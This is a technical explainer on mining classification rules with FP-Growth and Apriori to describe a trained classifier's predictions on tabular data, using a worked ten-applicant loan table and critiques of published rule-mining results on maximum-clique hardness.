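# Mining classification rules to explain a trained classifier on tabular data

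## What do a rule's support and confidence say about a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case it receives to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", and a hospital may use one to sort patient records into "sick" and "negative". Engineers rarely write the decision steps themselves. Instead, a learning algorithm trains the classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit past cases with known outcomes. Very often those cases are tabular data, meaning a table with one row per case and one column, or feature, for each fact about it, such as income, age or type of housing. Some models that do well on tabular data, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, hold many thousands of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model refused a loan.

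An analyst can describe a trained classifier without inspecting its internals by running it on a table, recording its prediction for each row, and searching the result for rules such as "if income is low and housing is rented, the model predicts refusal". Frequent-pattern algorithms, such as the widely used FP-Growth, can list every rule of this form with high enough support and confidence. Support is the share of all rows that meet the rule's conditions and receive its class. Confidence is the share of rows receiving that class among those that meet the conditions. Both are easy to compute but also easy to misread, partly because different papers use the same word for different fractions.

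### From shopping baskets to classes

Support and confidence come from retail. Bar codes had made it practical for shops to store the contents of each purchase, and Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, looked for an efficient way to find every regularity such as "90% of purchases that include bread and butter also include milk." They called such a regularity an association rule, and they called products items and purchases transactions. The 90% is the rule's confidence. Its support is the share of all purchases that contain bread, butter and milk together. Agrawal and colleagues warned against confusing the two, since confidence measures a rule's strength while support bears on its statistical significance. A shop also has little use for a strong rule that almost no purchase satisfies.

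They also let the user fix the conclusion in advance, for example by asking for all rules that end in Diet Coke. Classification needs the same restriction, with a class in place of the drink. Bayardo (1997) described mining classification rules as a special case of association rule mining, and found that the existing miners, unmodified, ran into combinatorial explosions on all but the simplest classification tables. Liu, Hsu and Ma (1998), in *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining*, named the restricted rules class association rules and built a classifier from them.

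Their translation from table to basket is still the standard one. Each pair of a feature and a value, such as "housing = rent", becomes an item, and a row becomes the set of its items plus a class label. A numerical column first needs discretisation, which cuts it into ranges that can each serve as an item. Huang (2025) notes in *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules* that turning columns with many values into yes-or-no items can multiply the number of items and lose information. If one range ends at an income of 30,000, two applicants on either side of that line share no income item, however close their incomes are.

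Liu and colleagues mined rules that predict the true classes and used those rules as the classifier. To explain an existing classifier, an analyst uses the same method to mine rules that predict the classifier's outputs instead of the true classes.

### The model's answers in place of the true ones

Before mining, the analyst replaces each row's true class with the class the model predicts. The rules then describe the model, including where it is wrong, whereas rules mined from the true classes would describe the applicants, patients or whatever else the rows represent.

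The idea of replacing the true labels with a classifier's predictions predates its use with association rules. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used a trained neural network as an "oracle" to relabel its own training examples, then grew a decision tree from the new labels. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, do the same with mined itemsets. One of their examples comes from the Adult dataset, a common benchmark in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A married salesperson with a capital gain of $15,024 earned more than that, but the neural network predicted the lower class. Moradi and Samwald collected the mined itemsets that matched the record and added up their confidences for each class. Four itemsets pointed to the lower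 class, with a total of 3.099, and two to the higher class, with a total of 1.161. The explanation therefore reproduced the network's prediction, as it was meant to, even though that prediction was wrong.

### Three rules on ten applicants

A small invented table makes the arithmetic visible. Ten people apply for a loan, and a trained model answers each application.

| Applicant | Income | Housing | Job length | Model's answer |
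|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | rent | short | refuse |
| 2 | low | rent | short | refuse |
| 3 | low | rent | short | refuse |
| 4 | low | rent | long | refuse |
| 5 | low | own | short | refuse |
| 6 | high | rent | long | approve |
| 7 | high | own | long | approve |
| 8 | high | own | long | approve |
| 9 | high | own | short | approve |
| 10 | high | own | long | approve |

Row 1 becomes the transaction {income = low, housing = rent, job = short, class = refuse}. An itemset is any set of items that can occur together in a transaction, for instance {housing = rent, class = refuse}, and a rule splits such an itemset into conditions and a class: "rent, so refuse". Let X stand for the conditions, c for the class and N for the number of rows. Let n(X) be the number of rows that satisfy the conditions, n(c) the number that the model assigns to the class, and n(X, c) the number for which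 both hold. Then:

- support = n(X, c) / N
- confidence = n(X, c) / n(X)
- class support = n(X, c) / n(c)
- base rate = n(c) / N
- lift = confidence / base rate

Five applicants rent (1, 2, 3, 4 and 6), and the model refuses four of them. The rule "rent, so refuse" has support 4/10 = 0.4 and confidence 4/5 = 0.8. The model refuses half of all applicants, so the base rate of "refuse" is 0.5 and the lift is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. This means the model refuses renters 1.6 times as often as it refuses applicants overall. The same calculations give the values for the other two rules in the table below.

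| Rule | Rows that satisfy the conditions | Refused among them | Support | Confidence | Class support | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rent, so refuse | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| low income, so refuse | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| rent and short job, so refuse | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The rules "low income, so refuse" and "rent and short job, so refuse" both have a confidence of 1.0, meaning that the model refuses every row in this table that meets either rule's conditions. They differ in support. Low income occurs in all five refusals, while renting with a short job occurs in only three, so the second rule's confidence is based on just three rows. Confidence describes only the model's outputs, so it doesn't show whether the model uses income or something that goes along with it.

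Adding a condition to a rule cannot raise its support, because every row that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one. Confidence can rise or fall, so a longer rule is not always more reliable. For example, "own home, so approve" covers rows 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the model approves four of them, so the rule's confidence is 0.8. Adding "short job" leaves only rows 5 and 9, of which the model approves one, so confidence drops to 0.5.

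The ten applicants also show why it matters whether rules are mined from the model's predictions or from the true outcomes. Suppose the bank had lent to all ten, applicants 1 to 4 had defaulted, and everyone else had repaid. The model's only error would be predicting that applicant 5 would default. In the true outcomes, "low income, so default" and "rent, so default" each have support 0.4 and confidence 0.8. In the model's predictions, that one error raises the confidence of the low-income rule to 1.0, while the renting rule stays at 0.8.

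With an accurate model and many rows, the two columns are nearly the same, so the choice between them matters less. *J-Miner* (2026) measured this for text classifiers built from language models, using short scorecards of 16 variables instead of mined rules. Over six tasks, scorecards fitted to a classifier's predictions agreed with the classifier on an average of 88.8% of unseen texts, compared with 88.7% for scorecards whose weights were refitted to the true labels. This is limited evidence that the choice matters little, because both versions used the same 16 variables, which had been selected using the classifier's predictions. The two columns differ only on rows where the classifier errs, so *J-Miner* also scores those rows separately.

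### One word, two fractions

Support divides by all rows, while class support divides by the rows of one class. The difference is modest on a balanced table like the one above but very large on an imbalanced one, where confusing the two can lead a reader to badly misjudge a rule.

Sharman and Hassini (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for Predicting and Explaining the Hardness of Graph-based...*, trained a classifier to predict which instances of the maximum clique problem are hard. The problem is to find the largest group of nodes in a network that all connect to one another. An instance counted as hard if none of three particular solvers found the answer, which happened in 111 of 3,287 instances. They then used FP-Growth to explain the classifier's predictions. Their best rule requires the number of nodes to be in the top quarter and two measures of the network's structure to be in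 the bottom quarter. They report a support of 0.8829, a confidence of 1 and a lift of 1 for this rule.

To save time, Sharman and Hassini ran the miner on only the 111 hard instances. Every row in that table is hard, so any rule that ends in "hard" has a confidence of 1. The base rate is also 1, so the lift has to be 1, although a rule that is always right would normally beat the base rate. The 0.8829 is a class support, meaning that the conditions hold for 98 of the 111 hard instances.

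Sharman and Hassini later checked the rule against the other instances and report that its conditions fail for 87.62% of them. That is enough to calculate the usual measures for the whole table. The conditions hold for about 393 of the 3,176 instances that are not hard, and for 98 hard ones, so they hold for about 491 in total. Support is then about 0.03, confidence about 0.20 and lift about 5.9. The rule is informative, because hard instances are about six times as common in the group it picks out as in the whole table. But about four in five instances in that group are not hard, which "confidence 1" does not show.

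The case also shows how easy it is to forget to replace the true labels with the classifier's predictions, the step that defines this kind of explanation. The 111 instances are the ones on which the solvers failed, not the ones that the classifier flagged, so the rule describes the solvers directly and the classifier only to the extent that the classifier was right. The classifier was wrong on only five of the 658 test instances, but four of those five were among the 22 hard instances, which are the kind the rule describes.

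Moradi and Samwald also use different terms. Their "class support" is the one defined above, but their "overall support" is the share of rows that contain an itemset, whatever class the model gives them. For "rent" in the loan table, overall support would be 0.5, while the support of "rent, so refuse" is 0.4. Comparing support values across papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines them.

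### Why confidence needs a base rate

A rule can have high confidence even when its condition makes its outcome less likely. *Beyond Market Baskets* (Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 1997) gives an example in which 25% of shoppers buy tea, 90% buy coffee and 20% buy both. The rule "tea, so coffee" has a support of 20% and a confidence of 0.20/0.25 = 80%, and would pass most thresholds. But tea buyers are less likely to buy coffee than shoppers overall, 90% of whom buy it. The rule's lift is therefore below 1, at 0.8/0.9 = 0.89.

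High confidence is often misleading for classifiers because many classifiers give one answer far more often than the other. If a model approves 90% of applicants, a rule that ends in "approve" with a confidence of 80% describes a group that the model approves less often than average. Confidence is therefore hard to judge without the base rate, which is missing from the list of itemsets in Moradi and Samwald's Adult results. Working for a private employer has a confidence of 0.783 for the lower income class. This item carries almost no information if the network puts 78% of all people in that class, but it carries some if the network puts 60% there, which would give a lift of 1.3.

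Lift also has a weakness, because its maximum depends on the class. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate. The maximum is 2 in the loan table, and two of the three rules reach it. A lift of 2 would be unremarkable for the hard clique instances, where the base rate is about 3.4% and the maximum is nearly 30. Lift is therefore a poor way to rank rules for a rare class against rules for a common one.

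The formula that Moradi and Samwald print for confidence is, taken literally, the formula for lift. It divides an itemset's frequency within a class by its frequency in the whole table, and (n(X, c)/n(c)) / (n(X)/N) equals confidence divided by the class's base rate. The values they report are nonetheless ordinary confidences. None exceeds 1, whereas lift exceeds 1 for any itemset that is more common in its class than in the whole table.

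A rule's confidence can also be compared with the rate in a narrower group than the whole table. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), which uses association rules to look for discriminatory behaviour in a classifier, does this with selective lift, a measure by Pedreschi and colleagues. Selective lift is the rule's confidence minus the confidence of the same rule for people who lack the sensitive characteristic. In the paper's example, the rule "Black and holds a master's degree, so low income" has a confidence of 0.90 and a selective lift of 0.50, so the confidence for other people with a master's degree is only 0.40. The same subtraction works on any item. In the loan table, the model refuses all three renters with short jobs and one of the two owners with short jobs, so the refusal rate among people with short jobs is 0.5 higher for renters, although two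 owners are very little evidence.

### Coverage and fidelity

Support, confidence and lift describe single rules. An explanation usually consists of several rules, and two further measures apply to the whole set. One of them, coverage, is the share of rows that satisfy the conditions of at least one rule in the set. "Low income, so refuse" alone covers half of the loan table. Adding "rent, so refuse" raises coverage to 0.6, but the only new row is applicant 6, whom the model approves, so higher coverage does not always mean a better description. Definitions of coverage also vary. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from a model that classifies the nodes of a network, reports coverage for each rule separately, as the share of test cases on which the rule fires.

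Fidelity is the share of rows on which the rules' predictions agree with the model's. Craven and Shavlik distinguish it from accuracy, which is agreement with the true classes. Computing either requires a prediction for every row, including rows that no rule covers. In the classifier of Liu and colleagues, the first rule that fits a row decides its class, and rows that no rule fits get a default class. With "approve" as the default, the single rule "low income, so refuse" reproduces all ten of the model's answers, a fidelity of 1.0. "Rent, so refuse" disagrees with the model on applicants 5 and 6, for a fidelity of 0.8. "Rent and short job, so refuse" disagrees on applicants 4 and 5 and also scores 0.8. Its confidence is perfect because it makes no false refusals, but it misses two of the model's refusals, which confidence does not count.

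Fidelity can be higher or lower than accuracy. On a heart-disease dataset, the trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted matched the true diagnosis in 81.8% of test cases and the network's answer in 94.1%. On a DNA dataset the order reversed, with 87.6% accuracy and 85.7% fidelity. Accuracy can also be higher in the loan table. If applicants 1 to 4 default and the others repay, "rent, so refuse" gives the right answer for nine applicants and the model's answer for eight. "Low income, so refuse" also gives the right answer for nine, so the two rules tie on accuracy, but the rent rule is clearly the worse description of the model.

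Rules can match a poor model perfectly, so high fidelity does not make the model good. The paper on node classification therefore reports the model's test accuracy beside the fidelity of the rules. Fidelity also trades off against rule length. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a decision tree only three levels deep agrees with an XGBoost ensemble of many trees on 92.1% of held-out rows. A deeper tree would agree more often, but its rules would be longer.

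## How does FP-Growth find the rules in a table of predictions?

An analyst can check a few conditions in the loan table by counting rows by hand, but a table with dozens of columns has far too many possible conditions for that. The analyst needs a program that finds every rule above a chosen support without trying every combination. The analyst first cuts numerical features into ranges, then writes each row as a set of items and adds the class that the model predicts for it. An algorithm such as FP-Growth then lists the frequent itemsets, which occur in at least a chosen number or share of rows. Each frequent itemset that contains a class and at least one other item gives a rule, and the last step is to compute the rule's confidence.

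### Cutting numbers into ranges

A mined rule can only use ranges set before mining starts, so the choice of cut points matters as much as the choice of algorithm. Suppose the ten applicants, in table order, earn 18, 21, 24, 27, 29, 34, 38, 45, 60 and 120 thousand a year. The model refuses the first five.

Equal-width discretisation divides the span from 18 to 120 into ranges of the same size. With two ranges, the single very high income of 120 puts the cut at 69, so nine applicants count as "low" and one as "high". The rule "low income, so refuse" then has a confidence of only 5/9, or 0.56, although the model refuses exactly those applicants who earn less than 30.

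Equal-frequency discretisation puts the same number of rows in each range. Here it cuts between 29 and 34, which gives the rule a confidence of 1.0. The confidence is this high partly because the model happens to refuse exactly half of the applicants. If it refused only the three lowest earners, the cut would be the same but the confidence would be 0.6.

A third method uses the classes to choose the cut points. Liu and colleagues used a procedure based on entropy, which measures how mixed the classes in a range are. A range with one class has an entropy of 0 bits, and a range split evenly between two classes has 1 bit. The procedure tries every possible cut and takes the one that leaves the lowest average entropy, weighted by the number of rows in each range. It then repeats this inside each range until another cut would reduce the entropy too little. For the ten incomes, a cut at 69 leaves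 0.89 bits and a cut between 29 and 34 leaves 0. Liu and colleagues used the true classes, but an analyst who wants to explain a model should use the model's predictions instead.

When a model returns a number instead of a class, its output must also be divided into ranges. *ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025), a second paper on the maximum clique problem, studies a neural network that gives each node of a graph a probability of belonging to the largest clique. Within each graph, it ranks the nodes by each feature and by the predicted probability, and divides each ranking into fifths. The top and bottom fifths of the probability serve as the classes.

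The paper describes dropping the middle three fifths of the nodes before mining, but the lifts it reports seem to be calculated over all nodes. One rule has a confidence of just under 0.5 and a lift of 2.497, which implies a base rate of 0.2. If only the top and bottom fifths were left in the table, each class would have a base rate of 0.5, so no lift could exceed 2.

Cutting each feature into fifths also makes their minimum confidence of 0.1 redundant. Each feature item covers about a fifth of the nodes, so a rule that reaches their minimum support of 0.05 has a confidence of at least 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

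### Why support allows pruning

Software usually stores the finished transactions in one-hot encoding, a table of ones and zeros with one column for each feature-value pair.

The loan table has eight items, made up of two values for each of three features and two classes. An itemset contains either one value or none from each of the four columns, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 80 possible nonempty itemsets. Counting how often each one occurs would be easy here, but with 20 two-valued features and two classes there are more than ten billion.

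Mining algorithms avoid most of this counting because adding a condition to an itemset can never raise its support, as the loan table showed. Every subset of a frequent itemset is therefore frequent. Once an itemset falls below the minimum support, the program can skip all its extensions, since none of them can be frequent. Confidence can rise when a condition is added, so the algorithms search by support and apply the confidence threshold afterwards.

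The first well-known algorithm to exploit this systematically was Apriori, by Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*. It reads the whole table once for each size of itemset. On the ten applicants, with a minimum count of 3, it would go as follows:

- The first pass counts the eight single items. All of them occur five times and survive.
- The second pass counts the 28 pairs of these items, of which 12 survive. Four of the 28, such as low income with high income, can never occur.
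- The third pass counts only triples whose three pairs all survived. There are eight of these, out of 32 that could occur, and all eight are frequent.
- The fourth pass counts two sets of four items, {low, rent, short, refuse} and {high, own, long, approve}, and both are frequent.

Apriori therefore counts 46 candidates and finds 30 frequent itemsets. It builds the candidates for each pass from the frequent itemsets of the previous pass, using two steps that don't read the data. Agrawal and Srikant give an example with five frequent triples, {1 2 3}, {1 2 4}, {1 3 4}, {1 3 5} and {2 3 4}. The join step merges triples that share their first two items, which produces {1 2 3 4} and {1 3 4 5}. The prune step then deletes {1 3 4 5} because its subset {1 4 5} is not frequent, so only {1 2 3 4} has to be counted. Earlier algorithms extended itemsets while reading the transactions, and would have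 formed five candidates from a single transaction that contained all five items.

Apriori still has to generate candidates and reread the table for each itemset size. Han, Pei and Yin calculated in *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation* (2000) that with 10,000 frequent items, Apriori must form more than 10 million pairs. They also found that to find one frequent itemset of 100 items, it must go through about 10^30 candidates, however well it is implemented.

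### FP-Growth on the five refused applicants

Han and colleagues proposed FP-Growth as the alternative. It reads the table twice, stores what it needs in a compressed tree called the frequent-pattern tree (FP-tree), and then mines that tree. The five applicants the model refuses are enough to show every step, again with a minimum count of 3.

In its first reading of the table, FP-Growth counts items. Low income occurs five times, renting four times and a short job four times. A long job and an owned home each occur once, so the algorithm drops them. It then sorts the remaining items from most to least frequent: low, rent, short. Rent and short are tied, and either order would give the same itemsets.

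FP-Growth builds the tree on its second reading of the table. Each row, with its items in the sorted order, becomes a path from the root. Where a row starts with the same items as an earlier one, it shares the existing nodes and adds 1 to their counts. Applicants 1, 2 and 3 all follow the path low, rent, short. Applicant 4 has a long job, an item that has already been dropped, so the path stops at rent. Applicant 5 owns a home, so the path goes from low straight to a new node for short.

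```
root
└── low: 5
    ├── rent: 4
    │   └── short: 3
    └── short: 1
```

Four nodes now represent 13 item occurrences. Sorting by frequency helps because it puts common items near the root, where many rows can share them. The algorithm also keeps a header table, which links each item to every node that carries it. It no longer needs the original table.

Mining starts with the least frequent item, "short", and follows its links to two nodes. The node with count 3 has rent and low above it, and the node with count 1 has only low. The counts on these upper nodes include applicants who do not have short jobs, so the algorithm replaces them with the count of the "short" node below. The result is a small table of the items that occur with "short", with {low, rent} three times and {low} once. Han and colleagues call this table the item's conditional pattern base. Low has a count of 4 in it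 and rent a count of 3, so both are frequent enough to keep.

The algorithm then builds a smaller FP-tree from the conditional pattern base and repeats the procedure on it. For "short", this tree is a single path with low (count 4) followed by rent (count 3). Every combination of items on a single path is frequent, and its count is the lowest count among its items, so the algorithm doesn't need to build any more trees. The combinations here are {low}, {rent} and {low, rent}. Adding "short" to each gives three frequent itemsets besides {short} itself.

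| Item | Conditional pattern base | Counts in it | Frequent itemsets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | {low, rent}: 3, {low}: 1 | low 4, rent 3 | {short}: 4, {low, short}: 4, {rent, short}: 3, {low, rent, short}: 3 |
| rent | {low}: 4 | low 4 | {rent}: 4, {low, rent}: 4 |
| low | empty | none | {low}: 5 |

The search for "rent" skips the "short" node below it, because the first step has already found every itemset that contains "short". FP-Growth therefore finds each of the seven itemsets only once, during the search for the itemset's last item in the sorted order.

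No item drops out of a conditional pattern base in this example, but many do on larger tables, and most of the pruning happens at this step. Han and colleagues show this with five shopping baskets and the same minimum count of 3. Item p lies on two paths. Two baskets follow the path with f, c, a and m above p, and one follows the path with c and b above it. Item f occurs in four baskets but with p in only two, so it drops out. Only c occurs with p in three baskets, so the program finds {p} and {c, p} and forms no larger set with p.

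Han and colleagues found FP-Growth about ten times as fast as Apriori, and the gap widened as the minimum support fell from 3% to 0.1%. They used artificial shopping data and their own implementations of both algorithms, so the exact factor is weak evidence about speed on tables of predictions. Their compression results are more relevant. Connect-4, a table of 67,557 positions from the board game, has 43 items per row. At a minimum support of 50%, it contains 2,219,609 occurrences of frequent items, which the FP-tree stores in 13,449 nodes. Short transactions overlap less and compress less well.

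### From itemsets to rules

The seven itemsets come from refused applicants only, so each becomes a rule that ends in "refuse". To compute each rule's confidence, the program must also count its itemset among the approved applicants.

| Conditions | Refused applicants | All applicants | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| rent | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| short | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| low, rent | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
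| low, short | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| rent, short | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| low, rent, short | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

Two rules have a confidence below 1 because the model approves applicant 6, who rents, and applicant 9, who has a short job. Without the count over all applicants, every confidence would be 1, as it was for the hard clique instances.

Mining all ten rows at once, with the class as an ordinary item, avoids this extra step. Of the 30 frequent itemsets that Apriori found above, 14 combine a class with at least one condition, seven for each class. Two contain only a class, and their counts give the base rates. The other 14 contain no class, but we need their counts as the denominators of the confidences. The pruning property guarantees that none of these denominators is missing, because if {rent, refuse} is frequent, so is {rent}.

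Another option is to keep the class out of the itemsets and record it on the tree. *CMAR*, a rule-based classifier from 2001 (Li, Han and Pei), stores each row's class at the last node of the row's path. Its version of FP-Growth counts the classes while it collects the rows that contain an itemset. For "rent" in the loan table, it would count four refusals and one approval, which immediately gives a confidence of 0.8 for refusal.

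The class counts also allow more pruning. With a minimum count of 2, {own, short} is frequent because applicants 5 and 9 both match it. But the model refuses one and approves the other, so each class has a count of only 1, and adding conditions can't raise it. The program can therefore stop extending {own, short}, whereas ordinary FP-Growth would continue.

### Why tables are harder than shopping baskets

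A supermarket stocks thousands of products, and a typical basket holds only a few. Most pairs of products rarely occur together, so Apriori discards nearly everything after a pass or two. A row in a table of predictions, by contrast, has exactly one item for every feature. If a feature has two values, at least one occurs in at least half the rows. Single items and pairs therefore tend to pass any reasonable threshold, as do many longer combinations.

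*Brute-Force Mining of High-Confidence Classification Rules* (Bayardo, 1997) reports that the usual pruning is often ineffective on classification tables until after several passes. With m features of l values each, there can be up to l^i times the number of ways to choose i features from m candidates with i items. Vote, one of the paper's test tables, has only 435 rows and 17 columns but allows more than ten billion itemsets, and plain Apriori overwhelmed a workstation with 64 megabytes of memory.

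Bayardo's modified version finished the same table in 3.7 seconds with a minimum confidence of 90%. It never combines two values of one feature, and it drops an itemset that has the same support as one of its subsets. It also stops extending a rule once the rule reaches the minimum confidence. With a minimum confidence of 100%, the search took 22 seconds because fewer short rules qualified and the program had to look at more long ones.

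The number of frequent itemsets depends mostly on the length of the longest one. A frequent itemset of three items has six smaller subsets that are also frequent, so the refused applicants have seven in all. An itemset of ten items gives 1,023 in total, and one of twenty gives more than a million. In an example from Han and colleagues, a group of rows shares 100 items. The tree needs only one path of 100 nodes, but FP-Growth still has to write out about 10^30 itemsets, too many to finish in practice.

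Ordinary datasets can produce tens of thousands of candidate rules. Liu and colleagues mined 26 benchmark tables at a minimum support of 1%, with a limit of 80,000 candidate rules in memory, and reached the limit on 16 of them. On one of these, a German credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, they found 69,277 rules with at least 50% confidence before reaching the limit, so the full number was higher.

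Faster computers let FP-Growth handle wider tables, but there is still a limit. *Discovering Association Rules in High-Dimensional Small Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2025) tested it on gene-expression tables, which have about 18,000 columns and fewer than 100 rows. The tests used a growing number of those columns and allowed only two conditions per rule. At 150 columns, FP-Growth took about 1,000 seconds on a laptop. The paper's own method, which trains a small neural network and extracts rules from it, was ten to a hundred times faster on the wide tables. It was slower than FP-Growth below about 30 columns, and many tables of loans or patients are that narrow.

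Discretisation adds to the problem in such data. Karabulut and colleagues labelled a gene "high" or "low" if its value lay more than one standard deviation above or below the mean, and "normal" otherwise. For bell-shaped data, about 68% of values are "normal". Even if the genes were independent, any three "normal" items would occur together in almost a third of the samples, and 150 columns contain 551,300 such triples.

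Explaining a classifier is easier because it requires only rules that end in a class. With two conditions per rule, 150 columns give 11,175 possible pairs of features. It therefore makes sense to fix the conclusion before mining and limit the number of conditions, though a limit of two will miss any group of rows that only a longer rule can describe.

### When the model rarely predicts a class

A rule cannot have more support than its class has rows, so a single minimum support for the whole table can exclude every rule for a rare class. In the clique dataset with 111 hard instances among 3,287, a minimum of 5% requires 165 rows, so no rule for "hard" can qualify, however reliable it is. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025), which mines rules from explanations of single predictions, reports the same problem in an earlier method, CEGA. According to CEGA's developers, association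 mining produced rules for only one class when the classes were very imbalanced.

Lowering the threshold for all instances works poorly. A minimum of 1% requires 33 rows, which is 30% of the hard instances. But the miner then also lists every combination shared by any 33 of the other 3,176 instances, and most of the output concerns the other class.

Mining the rare class separately avoids this. The analyst mines only the rows that the model assigns to that class, using a minimum class support, and then computes the rules' confidences on the full table. With a minimum of 30%, a combination must appear in at least 34 of the 111 hard rows, about the same as before, but the search skips combinations that are common only among the other rows. Alternatively, the analyst can mine the whole table and give each class its own minimum support.

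Neither approach adds data. Mining each class separately makes it easy to overlook how few rows support a rule, because 34 rows can be described as "30% of the class". The search also ignores the other classes, so it can find patterns that are just as common in them. If every applicant in the loan table borrowed in euros, "currency = euro" would have a class support of 1.0 among the refusals but a lift of exactly 1.

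### Closed itemsets

Many frequent itemsets are redundant because they appear in the same transactions as another itemset. All four refused renters have low incomes, so {rent} and {low, rent} describe the same four people. An itemset is closed if adding any other item would lose some of the transactions that contain it. {rent} is not closed because adding low income loses nobody, but {low, rent} is closed because adding a short job loses applicant 4.

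Among the refused applicants, four of the seven itemsets are closed: {low} with a count of 5, {low, rent} and {low, short} with 4 each, and {low, rent, short} with 3. These four are enough to recover the other three and their counts. The count of any frequent itemset is the highest count among the closed itemsets that contain it, so {rent} has a count of 4 and {rent, short} has a count of 3.

All four contain low income, because every refused applicant has it. Müller and colleagues give a slightly larger example in which one item also occurs in every transaction. The six transactions are bce, abde, abde, abce, abcde and bcd, where each letter is an item. If a frequent itemset must occur in at least three transactions, there are 19 frequent itemsets, but only seven are closed: b, be, abe, bc, bd, bce and abde. All seven contain b, because b occurs in every transaction.

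Keeping only the closed itemsets preserves the counts among the refused applicants, but not those among the approved. The rule "rent, so refuse", with a confidence of 0.8, is replaced by "low income and rent, so refuse", with a confidence of 1.0. The closed version is always at least as confident as the rules it replaces, because the added item excludes no refused applicants and can only exclude approved ones. But a reader who sees only the closed itemsets will not learn that the model approved one of the five renters.

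Closed itemsets also pick up items that carry no information. With the euro column added, the refused applicants have 15 frequent itemsets instead of seven. There are still four closed ones, but each now includes "currency = euro", which makes every rule longer. Bayardo's program instead keeps the shorter of two itemsets with equal support. It loses no confidences because it compares supports over the whole table. In the loan table, it would treat {rent, short} and {low, rent, short} as duplicates, since both cover only applicants 1 to 3, and would keep {rent, short}. It would keep both {rent} and {low, rent}, because only {rent} covers applicant 6.

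Mining algorithms can find closed itemsets directly, without first listing all the frequent itemsets. Pei, Han and Mao adapted the FP-tree for this in 2000, in an algorithm called CLOSET. Keeping only the closed itemsets shortens the list more as the minimum support falls. On Connect-4, at a minimum support of 95%, there are 2,205 frequent itemsets and 812 closed ones. At 70%, there are 4,129,839 frequent itemsets and 35,875 closed ones, which is about 115 times fewer but still too many to read.

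## What has frequent-pattern mining shown about real classifiers?

What an analyst learns from FP-Growth depends on which column supplies the class. Sharman and Hassini (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for Predicting and Explaining the Hardness*, mined the true outcomes of maximum-clique problems, although they wanted to explain a classifier. In their second paper, they mined a neural network's predictions. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Looking for Trouble*, mined a classifier's errors, which requires both the predictions and the true classes.

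### Which clique problems are hard?

Sharman and Hassini designed GCO-HPIF to predict which graphs a set of alternative solvers would fail on, so that a user could send those graphs straight to an exact solver. They began with 6,135 graphs of up to 388 nodes, and two exact solvers found the largest clique in every one. They kept the 3,287 graphs on which at least one of three other solvers failed. All three failed on 111 of these, the hard graphs.

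Each graph had 23 features, such as its number of nodes, its density and the eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix, a table of ones and zeros that records which nodes connect to which. The eigenvalues are numbers that summarise the graph's structure. Of the three kinds of classifier compared, a support vector classifier had the highest F1 scores. It needed only three features: the number of nodes and the two smallest eigenvalues.

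F1 combines the share of flagged cases that belong to a class with the share of the class that the classifier flags. The classifier flagged 19 of the 658 test graphs as hard, and 18 of those were among the 22 graphs that were actually hard, so F1 for the hard class is 2 × 18/(19 + 22) = 0.878. The weighted F1, which averages the two classes by size, is 0.9921, but a program that always answers "not hard" would score 0.950 on the same test. The 0.878 is better evidence that the classifier works, because that program would score 0 on the hard class.

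To explain the classifier, Sharman and Hassini cut each feature into quarters and ran FP-Growth on the 111 truly hard graphs with a minimum support of 10%. They list seven rules, all built from the classifier's three features, and give each rule's accuracy over all 3,287 graphs. A rule labels a graph "hard" when its conditions hold and "not hard" otherwise. The accuracies and class counts are enough to calculate each rule's confidence.

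| Conditions | Hard graphs that meet them (of 111) | All graphs that meet them | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| many nodes | 100 | 828 | 0.12 | 77.51% |
| low smallest eigenvalue | 101 | 822 | 0.12 | 77.76% |
| low second-smallest eigenvalue | 105 | 822 | 0.13 | 78% |
| both eigenvalues low | 100 | 625 | 0.16 | 83.69% |
| many nodes, low second-smallest eigenvalue | 100 | 559 | 0.18 | 85.70% |
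| many nodes, low smallest eigenvalue | 98 | 543 | 0.18 | 86.06% |
| all three conditions | 98 | 491 | 0.20 | 87.64% |

"Many" means in the top quarter of graphs, and "low" means in the bottom quarter. Sharman and Hassini prefer the last rule, which has the highest accuracy. But all seven rules are less accurate than always answering "not hard", which would be right 96.6% of the time because 3,176 of the 3,287 graphs are not hard.

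Much of the low confidence comes from the cut points. A quarter of the table holds about 822 graphs and only 111 graphs are hard, so no rule with a single condition can have a confidence above 111/822, or 0.135. Adding conditions helps less than it could because the three features are strongly correlated. Their quarters overlap in 491 graphs, compared with about 51 (1/64 of the table) if the features were unrelated. Narrower ranges would allow higher confidence, up to 0.68 for a range that holds a twentieth of the graphs.

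The rule is also a poor description of the classifier. The classifier flagged 2.9% of the test graphs as hard, while the rule's conditions hold for 14.9% of all graphs. If the classifier flags a similar share of the whole table, the two must disagree on at least 12% of it, so the rule's fidelity is at most about 88%. A rule that always answers "not hard" agrees with the classifier on 97% of the test graphs.

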